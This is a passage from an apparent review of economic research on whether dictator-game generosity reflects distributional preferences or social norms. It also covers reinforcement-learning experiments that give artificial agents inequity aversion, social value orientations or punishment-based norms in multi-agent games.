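| Averse to being behind | 6% | −1.93 | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.51 (not significant) | 119 (not significant) |

Strong altruists would pay more than a dollar to give a poorer partner a dollar, and this hardly changes when the model includes norms. In an ordinary dictator game, a linear model with these weights predicts an even split.

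When the model leaves out norms, the moderate altruists seem willing to pay about 11 cents to give a poorer partner a dollar. Once norms are included, their concern for poorer partners disappears, and they respond strongly to how appropriate a choice is instead. They still pay 4 or 5 cents to give a dollar to someone richer, which suggests that they prefer a larger total, so Carpenter and Robbett call them "efficiency-minded norm followers" in the 2022 version of their study. The abstract of the version published in 2024 shortens this to "norm followers."

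The third group would pay about 65 cents to take a dollar away from a richer partner. Its other weights are estimated very imprecisely because the group has so few people.

The two large groups differ less when a timer gives dictators an excuse. In that version, strong altruists also respond significantly to norms, and including the ratings lowers their ρ from 0.55 to 0.45. The share of people averse to being behind doubles to 12 per cent. Only one version of the experiment therefore supports the conclusion that half the population cares about outcomes and ignores norms, although strong altruists put a large weight on poorer partners in both versions.

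### Could people simply disagree about the norm?

The average rating may not match what a particular dictator considers appropriate. A dictator who believes in a stricter norm than most people do would give more than the average rating predicts, and the difference would appear in the model as altruism. Perhaps everyone follows norms, and the remaining weights on the partner's payoff reflect only disagreement about the norms.

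Carpenter and Robbett tested this by simulating dictators who always chose the option that their raters had scored higher, one for each rater, and fitting the same models to these choices. Without norms in the model, ρ was 0.98 for the simulated dictators without the timer and 0.88 with it, compared with about 0.34 for the real ones. The gap is weak evidence against the norm theory, because the simulated choices give no weight to money, which norm-dependent utility has always included.

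When the model included the average ratings, the simulated dictators' ρ fell to 0.05 and 0.10, neither significantly different from zero. The raters also disagreed about norms, so if such disagreement explained the real dictators' remaining concern for poorer partners, the simulated dictators should have shown a similar concern.

However, the simulation casts doubt on some of the differences between types. Without the timer, the simulated choices divided into two groups of similar size, one apparently generous towards richer partners and the other apparently envious of them, even when the model included the average ratings. Raters evidently disagreed about whether it is appropriate to help someone who already has more, so some real dictators who seem envious may be following a norm that half the population shares. But no simulated group put a weight on poorer partners close to the strong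 altruists' 0.53, so the strong altruists' generosity is harder to attribute to an unusual view of the norm.

### Why the two motives are hard to separate

The ratings depend heavily on both players' payoffs. When dictators had more than their partners under either option, raters scored the costly option about 0.8 points higher than the alternative if it helped the partner, and about 0.6 points lower if it hurt the partner. They also scored it about 0.8 points higher if it made the payoffs more equal. A dictator who gives money to a poorer partner usually raises the partner's payoff, narrows the gap and earns a better rating at the same time.

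If each extra cent for a poorer partner raises an option's rating by r, that cent is worth w + γr to the dictator. If r were the same in all 45 choices, the data could identify only this sum. A sum of 0.34 could mean that w is 0.34 and the dictator ignores norms, or that w is zero and the whole 0.34 comes from norms. The model can separate w from γ only because ratings rise faster in some choices than in others.

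This makes the estimates sensitive to the assumed shape of people's preferences. Carpenter and Robbett's model gives each unit of the partner's payoff the same weight, however large the gap between the players. If people care more about the partner when the gap is large, and raters' judgements follow the same pattern, γ will capture what is really a distributional preference. One estimate seems to reflect this overlap. With the timer, the norm followers' ρ is −0.18, which would mean that, apart from the norm, they would pay to make poorer people poorer. More plausibly, the model overestimates the weight on the ratings and compensates with a negative weight on the partner's payoff.

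Errors in measuring the norm bias the comparison in the other direction. The experimenter knows the payoffs exactly, but an average rating only approximates what each dictator thinks is appropriate. The worse the approximation, the weaker norms will appear and the more of their effect will be attributed to payoffs. This may be why, in the gift-exchange experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton, inequality predicted how employees responded to a colleague's effort and the ratings did not. Another possible explanation is that inequality matters more in that setting.

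The bully game avoids the overlap by changing the ratings while keeping the payoffs the same. Carpenter and Robbett's timer also did this, but only slightly. In choices that determined who was ahead, for example, the rating advantage of helping the partner fell from 0.48 to 0.29 points when the computer might have imposed the selfish option. With a γ of 26.5, that drop is worth about 5 cents, which is too little to change many choices between sums of several dollars. It is therefore unsurprising that ρ and σ barely differed between the two versions, and we can learn little about norms from their stability. A better test would present the same 45 choices to some dictators as giving and to others as taking.

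### The best evidence for distributional preferences

Distributional preferences would be of little use if people's weights changed from week to week. Bruhin and colleagues had students in Zurich make the same 117 choices twice, three months apart, and analysed the 160 who took part both times and chose consistently. Thirty-nine of the choices were pure dictator games, in which the partner had done nothing beforehand, and the other 78 came after the partner had treated the student kindly or unkindly.

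A mixture model again found three types. Strong altruists, about 40 per cent of the students, would pay 86 cents to give a poorer partner a dollar and 19 cents to give a richer one a dollar. Moderate altruists, about half, would pay 15 cents and 7 cents respectively. The remaining tenth would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone richer. Three months later, 76 per cent of the students fell into the same type, compared with about 42 per cent expected by chance for groups of these sizes.

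The partner's earlier behaviour mattered less than the payoffs. The average student would pay 33 cents to give a dollar to a poorer partner with whom they had no history, and at most 50 cents after the partner had been kind.

Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, which they attribute to the low price of helping in their experiment. Someone who will pay 15 cents but not 50 to give another person a dollar looks selfish in a game where helping costs 50 cents. The number of people who look selfish in a study therefore depends partly on how much helping costs.

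These results support distributional preferences in general more than inequity aversion in particular. Both large groups in Zurich put a positive weight on the payoffs of richer partners, whereas an inequity-averse person would put a negative weight on them. The evidence for inequity aversion is stronger outside universities. Fehr and Charness compiled studies that used the Equality Equivalence Test, in which people choose repeatedly between an equal and an unequal division while the experimenter varies the chooser's payoff in the unequal one.

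| Type | Five student samples | Four samples of the general population |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequity averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

The test offers an equal division in every choice, which might draw attention to equality. But students face the same choices and few of them are inequity averse, and Krawczyk and Le Lec found similar results when the fixed option was unequal. Three further studies, from Denmark and Switzerland, derived the groups from the data and found that altruistic and inequity-averse people together made up between two-thirds and 85 per cent of the population. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences and only a minority are mainly selfish.

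The types are fairly stable in these populations as well. In *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) report that 60 per cent of 2,583 Germans, sorted into four types, were in the same type two years later. Among 415 Swiss people, sorted into three types, 68 per cent were in the same type after three years. The types also predict political views. Among Swiss people with above-median incomes, the inequity averse supported redistribution 0.57 standard deviations more than the selfish did, although it would probably cost them money.

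However, the stability of the types does not show that the underlying motive is distributional. People who faced the same choices twice also faced the same norms twice, so a stable norm weight would produce stable types too. Carpenter and Robbett found much the same three types as Bruhin and colleagues when they left norms out. Once they included norms, they found that the moderate altruists were responding to appropriateness. The same may be true of the moderate altruists in Zurich, where nobody collected appropriateness ratings.

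### Does one person's inequity aversion carry over to other games?

A stronger test is whether weights estimated from a person's choices in one game predict that person's choices in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) compared the same people's behaviour across several games and found that inequity aversion predicted average behaviour better than it predicted individual behaviour.

Bruhin and colleagues predicted individuals' behaviour more successfully, using their three types. Their students also played ten trust games. If a partner trusted them, students could keep 1,200 points and leave the partner nothing, or give up some points so that the partner received 900. Age, personality and similar characteristics explained 6 per cent of the variation in who repaid trust. Adding predictions based on each student's type raised this to 35 per cent. Adding a separate set of weights for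 each student raised it by only another 2.5 percentage points, so the three types contained most of the information useful for prediction.

But the types did not fully predict who would repay trust. Students who were averse to being behind put no significant weight on a poorer partner's money, so their type implied that they would never repay trust. They repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists, who were also more trustworthy than predicted when repaying cost little. Bruhin and colleagues suspect this is because the partner's good intentions are especially obvious in a trust game. A norm of repaying trust would also explain it, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's raters considered returning half of the money much more appropriate than returning none.

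People with stable preferences can still behave differently in different games. Fehr and Charness describe someone who rejects a low offer from another person but accepts the same offer from a random device. An economist who assumes inequity aversion will conclude that this person's preferences have changed, because the payoffs are identical, while one who assumes that people punish unkindness will see a single, stable preference. Similarly, a person with a constant γ should behave differently wherever the norm ratings differ.

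### Would a better utility function help?

Some of the weight these models place on the partner's payoff may come from motives they leave out. One candidate is a Kantian motive, which leads people to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimate it alongside social preferences in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*. Strategic games are better for detecting this motive than the standard dictator game. If two people are equally likely to be the dictator and both follow the rule of giving s dollars out of $10, each gets 10 − s dollars half the time and s dollars the other half. The average is $5 whatever s is, so the Kantian motive alone gives no reason to share.

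In Carpenter and Robbett's experiment, many sacrifices increased the pair's total payoff, and a coin toss decided whose choice counted. A Kantian dictator, who chooses as they would want everyone to choose, would therefore prefer the larger total, whether they had more or less than their partner. This may explain some of the norm followers' small concern for richer partners.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 476 utility functions, which differ, for example, in whether large payoffs count disproportionately and whether people compare their payoff with a reference point. The best one has separate terms for the person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy when behind and guilt when ahead. In an experiment, 73 students on average valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other person's.

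The separate terms matter because Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot represent someone who wishes others well and also dislikes falling behind them. But Stanley and colleagues chose the function that best fitted people's predictions of what others would do, so it may describe students' expectations of others more accurately than their own behaviour. The students earned course credit instead of money and had eight seconds for each response. About 16 per cent appeared to prefer lower payoffs for themselves, which suggests that some estimates reflect haste or indifference to the points.

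Searching through formulas built from payoffs also cannot show how much of the altruism is respect for a norm, because that requires ratings of what people consider appropriate. Fehr and Charness note in their review that very little research has measured norms and preferences together, and cite Carpenter and Robbett as an exception. They also point out that people may internalise a norm until it becomes a preference, and that economists know little about how this happens. A person who has come to value equality in this way might give the same amount whether or not others considered it appropriate, so the ratings would not show where the preference came from.

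## Can each theory be rewritten to explain the other's evidence?

Supporters of each theory have revised it to explain results that once counted against it, which has made the two theories harder to tell apart. Some economists who explain sharing through payoffs now let a payoff's value depend on who held the money at the start or on what people expected to receive. Some who explain it through norms now calculate the norms from payoffs, so that nobody can invent a norm to suit each new result.

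### Pleasure in giving, displeasure in taking

A pure altruist cares only how much money each person ends up with. Around 1990, James Andreoni proposed that many people are impure altruists, who also enjoy the act of giving. Economists call this pleasure a warm glow, and call the displeasure of taking a cold prickle. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-Based Altruism*, give a simple formula, which in different letters is

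U = x + g · G − c · T

Here x is the dictator's payoff, G is the amount the dictator gives, and T is the amount the dictator takes. The strength of the warm glow is g, and the strength of the cold prickle is c.

If an experimenter moves $1 from the dictator's endowment to the recipient's, a dictator who cares only about final payoffs should give $1 less, which restores the division they preferred. In experiments, dictators reduce their gifts by less than $1, and the warm glow helps to explain why. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, varied the recipient's endowment and found that impure altruism could account for the choices of 66 per cent of dictators and pure altruism for 40 per cent. Impure altruism was bound to do at least as well, because pure altruism is a special case of it. Neither model fitted the other 34 per cent of dictators.

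A warm glow might also explain why List's dictators gave less when they could take, if leaving money alone feels like giving it. Edward Millner, one of the three researchers, made this argument to his university's news service, VCU News (2014). Suppose a dictator wants the glow of giving up $1. If he can only give, he gives $1. If he can also take up to $1, he does nothing, because leaving that dollar alone already feels like giving it. If he can take up to $5, he takes $4 and leaves $1. These amounts are close to the median transfers that List found with windfall money. But this dictator should also take $4 when both people have earned their money, and List's median dictator took nothing in that case.

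Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, tested whether not taking is the same as giving. Their games allowed the same final payoffs but started from different amounts, so the dictator had to take more in some games than in others to reach the same division. By Breitmoser and Vorjohann's count, 106 dictators made nine decisions each. Recipients tended to earn more when the dictator had to take more to reach a given division, whereas the starting amounts would not have mattered if not taking felt like giving. Korenok and colleagues conclude that the cold prickle of taking is stronger than the warm glow of giving.

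The result supports Krupka and Weber's finding from the bully game, and does so across a range of starting amounts. Impure altruism can account for it if the cold prickle from taking (c) is larger than the warm glow from giving (g). But it is then no longer a purely distributional theory, because the value of a division depends on how the dictator reached it. It resembles norm-dependent utility with two fixed ratings, one for giving and one for taking. Because the ratings are fixed, it does not explain why taking is more acceptable when nobody has earned the money. Breitmoser and Vorjohann also note that a c larger than g conflicts with evidence from public goods games.

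### Altruism with reference points

Breitmoser and Vorjohann keep the idea that altruists care how well off other people are, but change the measure of being well off. They borrow it from prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. Their dictator's utility has the form

U = v(x − r₁) + a · v(y − r₂)

where x and y are the two payoffs, r₁ and r₂ are the dictator's and the recipient's reference points, and a is the weight on the recipient. A loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, and each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before.

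In List's game the dictator has $10 and the recipient $5. Suppose the dictator's reference point is $5 and the recipient's is $6, because the dictator thinks the recipient is hoping for a dollar. Let v be the square root of a gain, or minus twice the square root of a loss, and let a be 0.2.

| Action | Dictator, recipient | Value of own payoff | Value of recipient's payoff, times 0.2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
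| Give $2 | $8, $7 | 1.73 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
| Give $1 | $9, $6 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Give nothing | $10, $5 | 2.24 | −0.40 | 1.84 |
| Take $1 | $11, $4 | 2.45 | −0.57 | 1.88 |
| Take $5 | $15, $0 | 3.16 | −0.98 | 2.18 |

This dictator gives $1 when taking is impossible and takes everything when it is allowed. The ranking has two peaks because the first dollar below the recipient's reference point bothers the dictator most. Once the recipient is well below that point, taking more adds little discomfort.

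With fixed reference points, however, an option to take $1 would not change the dictator's choice, since giving $1 is still better. The model explains List's $1 version by assuming that the option lowers the recipient's reference point, because the recipient can no longer count on keeping $5. If the reference point falls to $5, giving nothing is worth 2.24, giving $1 is worth 2.20 and taking $1 is worth 2.05, so the dictator gives nothing. Drouvelis found a shift of this kind in Botswana.

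Endowments also change the reference points. If people expect to keep more of their own endowment than they receive of someone else's, the recipient's reference point is higher in the bully game, where the recipient starts with $5, than in a game where the recipient starts with nothing, and the dictator's is lower. Both changes favour the recipient, which is the direction Krupka and Weber found.

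The model can also explain why dictators pay to leave. Suppose both people's reference points are $5 out of $10, and a is 0.6. The best division is then an even split, which is worth zero because it puts both people at their reference points. Leaving with $9 is worth 2, because a recipient who never hears of the game has no hopes that could be disappointed. In the private version run by Dana and colleagues, the recipient has no such hopes even if the dictator stays. With the same numbers, staying and giving $1 is then worth 2.6, more than leaving. The model therefore fits the private version better than the expectations model that Dana and colleagues proposed, which predicted no gifts there.

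A model with so many adjustable quantities can fit the data well even if it is wrong, so Breitmoser and Vorjohann estimated their model on some experiments and used it to predict others. They used about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in nine studies. Adding reference points improved the predictions regardless of which experiments they used for estimation. Adding a warm glow and cold prickle, or envy and guilt, did not reliably improve predictions over altruism alone.

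This dictator still cares only about how well off each person is, so the model stays close to the outcome-based tradition. But how well off someone is now depends on a reference point as well as the final payoff, and reference points are hard to identify. The theory allows them to reflect endowments, expectations or a mixture, and they may differ between people. If economists infer them from the gifts themselves, they can explain almost any gift. The model also can't explain why people wait at a red light on a screen. It can explain why the word "steal" makes people more generous only if the word changes what they think the other person expects.

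### Moral reference points

Cox, List and colleagues propose a smaller change, to the rule for consistent choice. Under the Contraction Axiom, a person who chooses an option should still choose it when other options are removed. They allow exceptions only if removing those options also moves a moral reference point. This point is a pair of payoffs that the economist calculates from the endowments and the least that each person might receive under the rules of the game. If the point moves in one person's favour, the dictator's choice may move the same way.

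In List's baseline, the recipient ends up with at least $5. The option to take $1 lowers this minimum to $4, and the option to take $5 lowers it to nothing, so under the theory dictators may leave less. In the bully game, dictators have a weaker claim because their endowment is smaller.

The same idea applies to games in which people either pay into a shared fund or take money out of one. In *Rational Choice in Games with Externalities and Contractions*, Cox, Sadiraj and Tang (2019) observe that people behave differently in the two kinds of game even when the possible payoffs match, and they amend one of Amartya Sen's consistency conditions to allow for the difference. In *Morally Monotonic Choice in Public Good Games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Tang (2022) apply moral reference points to the puzzle of why taxes spent on a public good do not replace voluntary contributions one for one.

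Because these reference points are observable, an economist can't adjust them after seeing the choices. However, the theory predicts only the direction of a change, not its size. It also no longer assumes that only final payoffs matter, although it still doesn't require measuring what anyone considers moral. If the theory is right, rewording the experiment without changing the endowments or options should not affect people's choices.

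### Is the norm account circular?

Critics of the norm account object that it can explain anything, since its supporters can name a norm for any behaviour. In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020) take this objection seriously and describe it as a worry about too many "modeler degrees of freedom". They compare it with George Stigler and Gary Becker's advice that economists assume stable preferences and look for explanations in prices and incomes.

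Researchers usually answer the objection that norm theory is circular by measuring the norm separately from the choices it is meant to explain, as Krupka and Weber did. The theory is then not circular, because people's ratings of how appropriate each action is could fail to predict those choices.

But measuring norms answers only part of the objection. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point out that it still allows norms to vary in any way between groups and situations. A survey shows that people are more lenient about giving nothing when taking is possible, but it doesn't explain why, and it provides no prediction for a game that nobody has rated.

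### Calculating a norm from payoffs

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov therefore propose a formula for the norm itself. It starts from the disappointment people feel when they could have had more.

1. For each possible result, take one person and find every other result that would have paid that person more. Add up the differences. The sum is the person's dissatisfaction with the result.
2. Do the same for everyone else involved, and add the sums together.
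3. Give the result with the lowest total a rating of 1 and the result with the highest total a rating of −1. Place the others in between, in proportion.

Suppose the dictator has $10, the recipient has $5, and the dictator can give nothing, $1 or $2. If the dictator gives nothing, the recipient gets $1 less than under one alternative and $2 less than under the other, which adds up to a dissatisfaction of 3. The dictator could not have had more and has no dissatisfaction. If the dictator gives $1, each person could have had $1 more, so the total is 2. If the dictator gives $2, the recipient has no dissatisfaction and the dictator has 3. Giving $1 is the norm because it has the lowest total. The table shows how the totals change when the dictator can also take money.

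| Action | Dictator can only give | Can also take $1 | Can also take $1 or $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $2 | – | – | 10 |
| Take $1 | – | 6 | 7 |
| Give nothing | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Give $1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Give $2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Adding one taking option makes giving nothing as appropriate as giving $1, and adding a second makes giving nothing the norm. A dictator who gave $1 out of respect for the norm then has no reason to give anything, even though the $1 would do as much for the recipient as before.

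Under the formula, the most appropriate result in any two-person game with a fixed total is the middle one, with as many better results as worse ones for each person. For List's game, this gives a norm of giving $2.50 in the baseline, $2 when dictators can take $1, and nothing when they can take $5. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point to clusters of dictators at $2.50 in the baseline and at zero in the $5 version, but they found no clear cluster at $2 in the $1 version.

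The formula also explains why an option that is no longer available can matter. In an experiment by McCabe and colleagues, one player chose between 25 points each and a split of 30 for themselves and 15 for the other player. When this was the only decision in the game, 33 per cent chose the equal split. When the other player had first turned down 20 points each to give them the choice, 65 per cent did. The payoffs were the same both times, so a preference over final payoffs cannot explain the difference. According to the formula, someone left with 15 after turning down 20 has more to resent, so the selfish choice is less appropriate. Gratitude for the other player's trust would explain the result equally well.

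### What the calculated norm gets wrong

The formula's clearest problem is the evidence that first made norms persuasive. The standard game and the bully game have the same eleven possible results, so the formula gives them the same ratings. But Krupka and Weber's raters judged taking more harshly than giving, and more dictators split evenly in the bully game. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov can repair this by giving extra weight to the dissatisfaction of someone who loses money they already owned. They add that this weight must come from other evidence, because otherwise researchers could again adjust the theory to fit the results, which the formula was meant to prevent.

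The formula also gives the wrong norm for List's $1 version. Juan-Bartroli (2025) points out in *On Injunctive Norms* that Krupka and Weber's raters considered the even split, a gift of $2.50, the most appropriate whether or not dictators could take $1.

Juan-Bartroli offers a different calculation, based on the Kantian motive of considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It rates a gift of s dollars out of $10 by its average value across the two roles:

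N(s) = ½ · v(10 − s) + ½ · v(s)

An even split is best only because v rises more slowly as a person gets richer, so an extra dollar is worth more to whoever has less. Adding an option to take money doesn't change which action is best, but it raises the ratings of the other actions because people now compare them with something worse.

This fits the ratings better than the first formula does, but the choices less well. In the basic version of Juan-Bartroli's model, the rescaling leaves each dictator's ranking of the old actions unchanged, so it cannot explain why List's dictators stopped giving. Explaining that requires a modified utility function.

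Juan-Bartroli also collected new ratings from 203 people in Toulouse. They still preferred an even split when the dictator had done all the work to earn the money, although a smaller gift would be more appropriate under the theory. In another game, each euro put into a shared fund returned only 80 cents in total to a group of four. If everyone contributed, everyone would end up poorer, so contributing is inappropriate under the theory, but the raters approved more of larger contributions. Juan-Bartroli responds by adding a second element to the norm, a concern for what other people receive.

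### Distributional concern inside the norm

If people build norms out of feelings about payoffs, then a concern for how money is distributed has not disappeared from the norm account. It has become part of the norm. In the standard dictator game this is literally true of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's formula. Set the total at 1 and let d be the gap between the two payoffs. The calculated rating of any division is then 1 − 2d², so a dictator who keeps x has utility

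U = x + φ(1 − 2d²)

where φ is the weight on the norm. Apart from a constant, this is inequity aversion with a squared penalty, the kind of curved penalty that Fehr and Schmidt needed to explain small gifts.

Breitmoser and Vorjohann reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, using their estimates of how well off each player would feel to predict Krupka and Weber's ratings. The ratings correlated strongly with a measure of social welfare that, in the tradition of John Rawls, judges a situation by how well off the worst-off person is.

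The motive is still different, even where the formula is the same. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's dictator has no direct interest in the recipient's money, and wants only to do what takes everyone's disappointment into account. The gift would therefore change if different people's disappointment counted. In the 2021 version of the theory, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that many disagreements about norms are disagreements about who counts. For example, people who count animals' disappointment see eating meat differently from people who don't.

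Not every norm has to come from payoffs, either. In *A Model of Social Duties*, Ellingsen and Mohlin (2026) distinguish duties that depend on an action's consequences from duties that do not, but they assume that breaking a duty lowers a person's utility in proportion to the harm it does to others. In a 2022 version, they read a negative appropriateness rating as a sign that an action violates someone's entitlement. On that reading, ownership helps determine whether an action is a violation, and payoffs determine how bad the violation is. For example, a dictator who gives $4 out of $10 (rated 0.14) respects the recipient's entitlement, while one who reaches the same division by taking $1 (rated −0.09) narrowly violates it.

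### Where the theories still disagree

The rewritten theories make different predictions when the payoffs stay the same and something else changes.

| Change or comparison | Final payoffs only | Altruism with reference points | Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator must take more to reach the same division | No effect | Recipient gets more | No effect, unless ownership has extra weight |
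| The same division appears twice among the options | No effect | No effect | The norm shifts |
| Only the wording changes | No effect | No effect, unless expectations change | No effect |
| People who obey pointless rules, compared with others | No difference | No difference | They respond more to the options available |

On the first row, the evidence from Korenok and colleagues and from the bully game favours reference points over the unweighted norm. All three theories have difficulty explaining the effects of wording. A norm calculated from payoffs cannot reflect the difference between "steal" and "give", as measured ratings can, so the formula is more precise but loses some of what the norm account could explain.

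The prediction in the second row is stranger. If the list in the earlier example shows the option of giving $2 twice, the norm theory counts the missed $2 twice for a recipient who gets less, which makes giving $1 and giving $2 equally appropriate. Someone who cares only about payoffs has no reason to respond to the repetition. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov cite a 2021 experiment by Panizza and colleagues that tested repeated results directly, and describe it as one of two "rather successful" tests of their theory.

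The last row also has some support. In *Meta-Context and Choice-Set Effects in Mini-Dictator Games* (2019), Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli gave people a series of choices between two divisions and measured the norms for them. The available options affected how generous people were, and this effect was correlated with how readily a person followed rules. Neither reference points nor a warm glow predicts that correlation. Panizza and colleagues also found a separate effect of options that people knew were possible in principle but could not choose. That is a problem for any theory based only on the options currently available, including the simplest reading of the dissatisfaction formula.

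The two ways of calculating norms could also be tested against each other by giving a dictator €10 and capping the gift at €5. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's formula makes €2.50 the most appropriate gift, because it is the middle of the range, while Juan-Bartroli's makes it €5. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov report that when Cox and colleagues restricted the range of gifts, average gifts were mostly close to the middle. But dictators usually give 20 to 30 per cent of their money anyway, so an average near €2.50 would be weak evidence that €2.50 is the norm.

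A range from €5 to €10 would be more informative. The middle gift, €7.50, would leave the dictator with a third of what the recipient gets, and the smallest gift allowed would be the even split. Selfish and inequity-averse dictators would both give €5, so their choices would not show which gift people consider most appropriate. Researchers could find out by asking people to rate the gifts, without anyone playing the game, but Juan-Bartroli knew of no study that had done so.

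## What happens when artificial agents are given either motive?

Economists have to infer people's motives from their choices, but an engineer can write a motive into an artificial agent and observe how the agent behaves. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Part of the reward comes from the game, such as a point for each apple the agent collects, and the engineer can add another part, called an intrinsic reward. For example, subtracting points whenever an agent is ahead of the others trains it to act as if it disliked being ahead.

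### Penalties for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built Fehr and Schmidt's preferences into groups of five agents that collect apples in a simple video game. In such a game the rewards arrive at different moments, so comparing them instant by instant would make little sense. Each agent therefore has a running score, e, which fades a little at every step and rises with each new reward. The agent learns to maximise

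u = r − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

where r is the agent's reward from the game at that moment, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents' scores, eⱼ.

The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked it bare. In either game, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to cooperate in either game.

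In Cleanup, a penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to consistently clear large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. A penalty for being behind had no effect there, but it worked better in Harvest, where even one agent with this penalty could protect the apples by fining agents that picked too many. The group lost much of its gain to the fines.

These agents weigh inequality differently from people. The best results came from weighting being behind (α = 5) a hundred times as heavily as being ahead (β = 0.05). In the human experiments that Nunnari and Pozzi combined, the average weight on being ahead was the larger of the two. β is also hard to compare with human estimates because the running score penalises an agent for the same apple repeatedly. If the score keeps 95 per cent of its value at each step, a lead of one apple counts about 20 times, so a β of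 0.05 adds up to a penalty of about one apple.

The penalties also worked because of their timing, which has little to do with fairness. Picking the last apple in a patch rewards the agent immediately but does its damage much later, so the damage is hard to learn about by trial and error. A penalty for inequality arrives at about the same time as the selfish act. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. Their result therefore shows that inequity aversion can be a useful training signal, but it is weaker evidence about whether inequity aversion is a good description of why people cooperate.

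An appendix describes three two-player games based on the dictator game. Agents with a penalty for being ahead gave apples away even when this only reduced their own reward, and purely selfish agents did not. One game involves taking, but it is very different from the bully game. The poorer player can press a button that removes the richer player's remaining apples, and nobody receives them. Agents with a penalty for being behind pressed the button. Because the payoffs differ between the three games, comparing them cannot show whether an agent treats giving and taking differently.

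### Agents with different orientations

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, the psychologists' measure, which they expressed as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° means that it gets the same as the others on average, and 90° means that the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is

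U = r − w · |target angle − actual angle|

where w is the weight on hitting the target. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played together at a time. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The games were Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table shows the total reward per game and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

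| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents with a target of 45° are the closest to inequity aversion, and in Cleanup they produced almost nothing. This may be partly because the formula uses an angle, which depends only on the ratio of the rewards. Five agents with one apple each are therefore as close to the target as five agents with a hundred each.

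The fully altruistic populations earned a lot and divided it very unequally. Every agent's target was for the others to have everything, but some agents still had to eat the apples to collect the reward. Most agents worked for the group, and a few specialised in eating the apples.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. In Harvest, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones; in Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But the two kinds of population shared only one average, 45°, and at that average mixing made little difference to the total reward. The gap in Harvest was about 100 points, less than half the standard deviation across the mixed populations. The researchers had also chosen w by testing which value worked best for altruists, which may have put the other uniform populations at a disadvantage. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to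 Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) continues in this direction and makes the case for mixed populations in its title.

### Norms that depend on punishment

Several researchers have added norms to these games by letting agents punish one another. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) asked whether pointless rules can help a group. In the design described in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, but the poison acts only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point. This delay makes the cause hard to discover.

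One version of the game has a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. When an agent eats it, the other agents see that agent change colour, and any agent that then hits the offender with a punishing beam gains 15 points overall, while the offender loses 35. Another version adds a pointless taboo on a harmless berry. The extra rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, and they learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably than agents in the first version. They also did better in the middle stages of learning.

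These agents comply only because of the penalty. A hit takes away 35 points and a berry adds 4, so an agent gains on average by eating a harmless forbidden berry whenever the chance of a hit is below about 11 per cent. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo distinguish four motives for obeying rules, and these agents have only one of them, the incentive. Many people wait at a red light on a screen when nobody can punish them, but nothing in this reward would lead the agents to do the same.

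*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the group decide what is taboo, whereas in Köster's game the programmer decides. Each agent has a classifier, a small network that learns from past punishments to predict whether the group would disapprove of another agent's recent behaviour. The agent earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would disapprove of, and receives a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing anything else.

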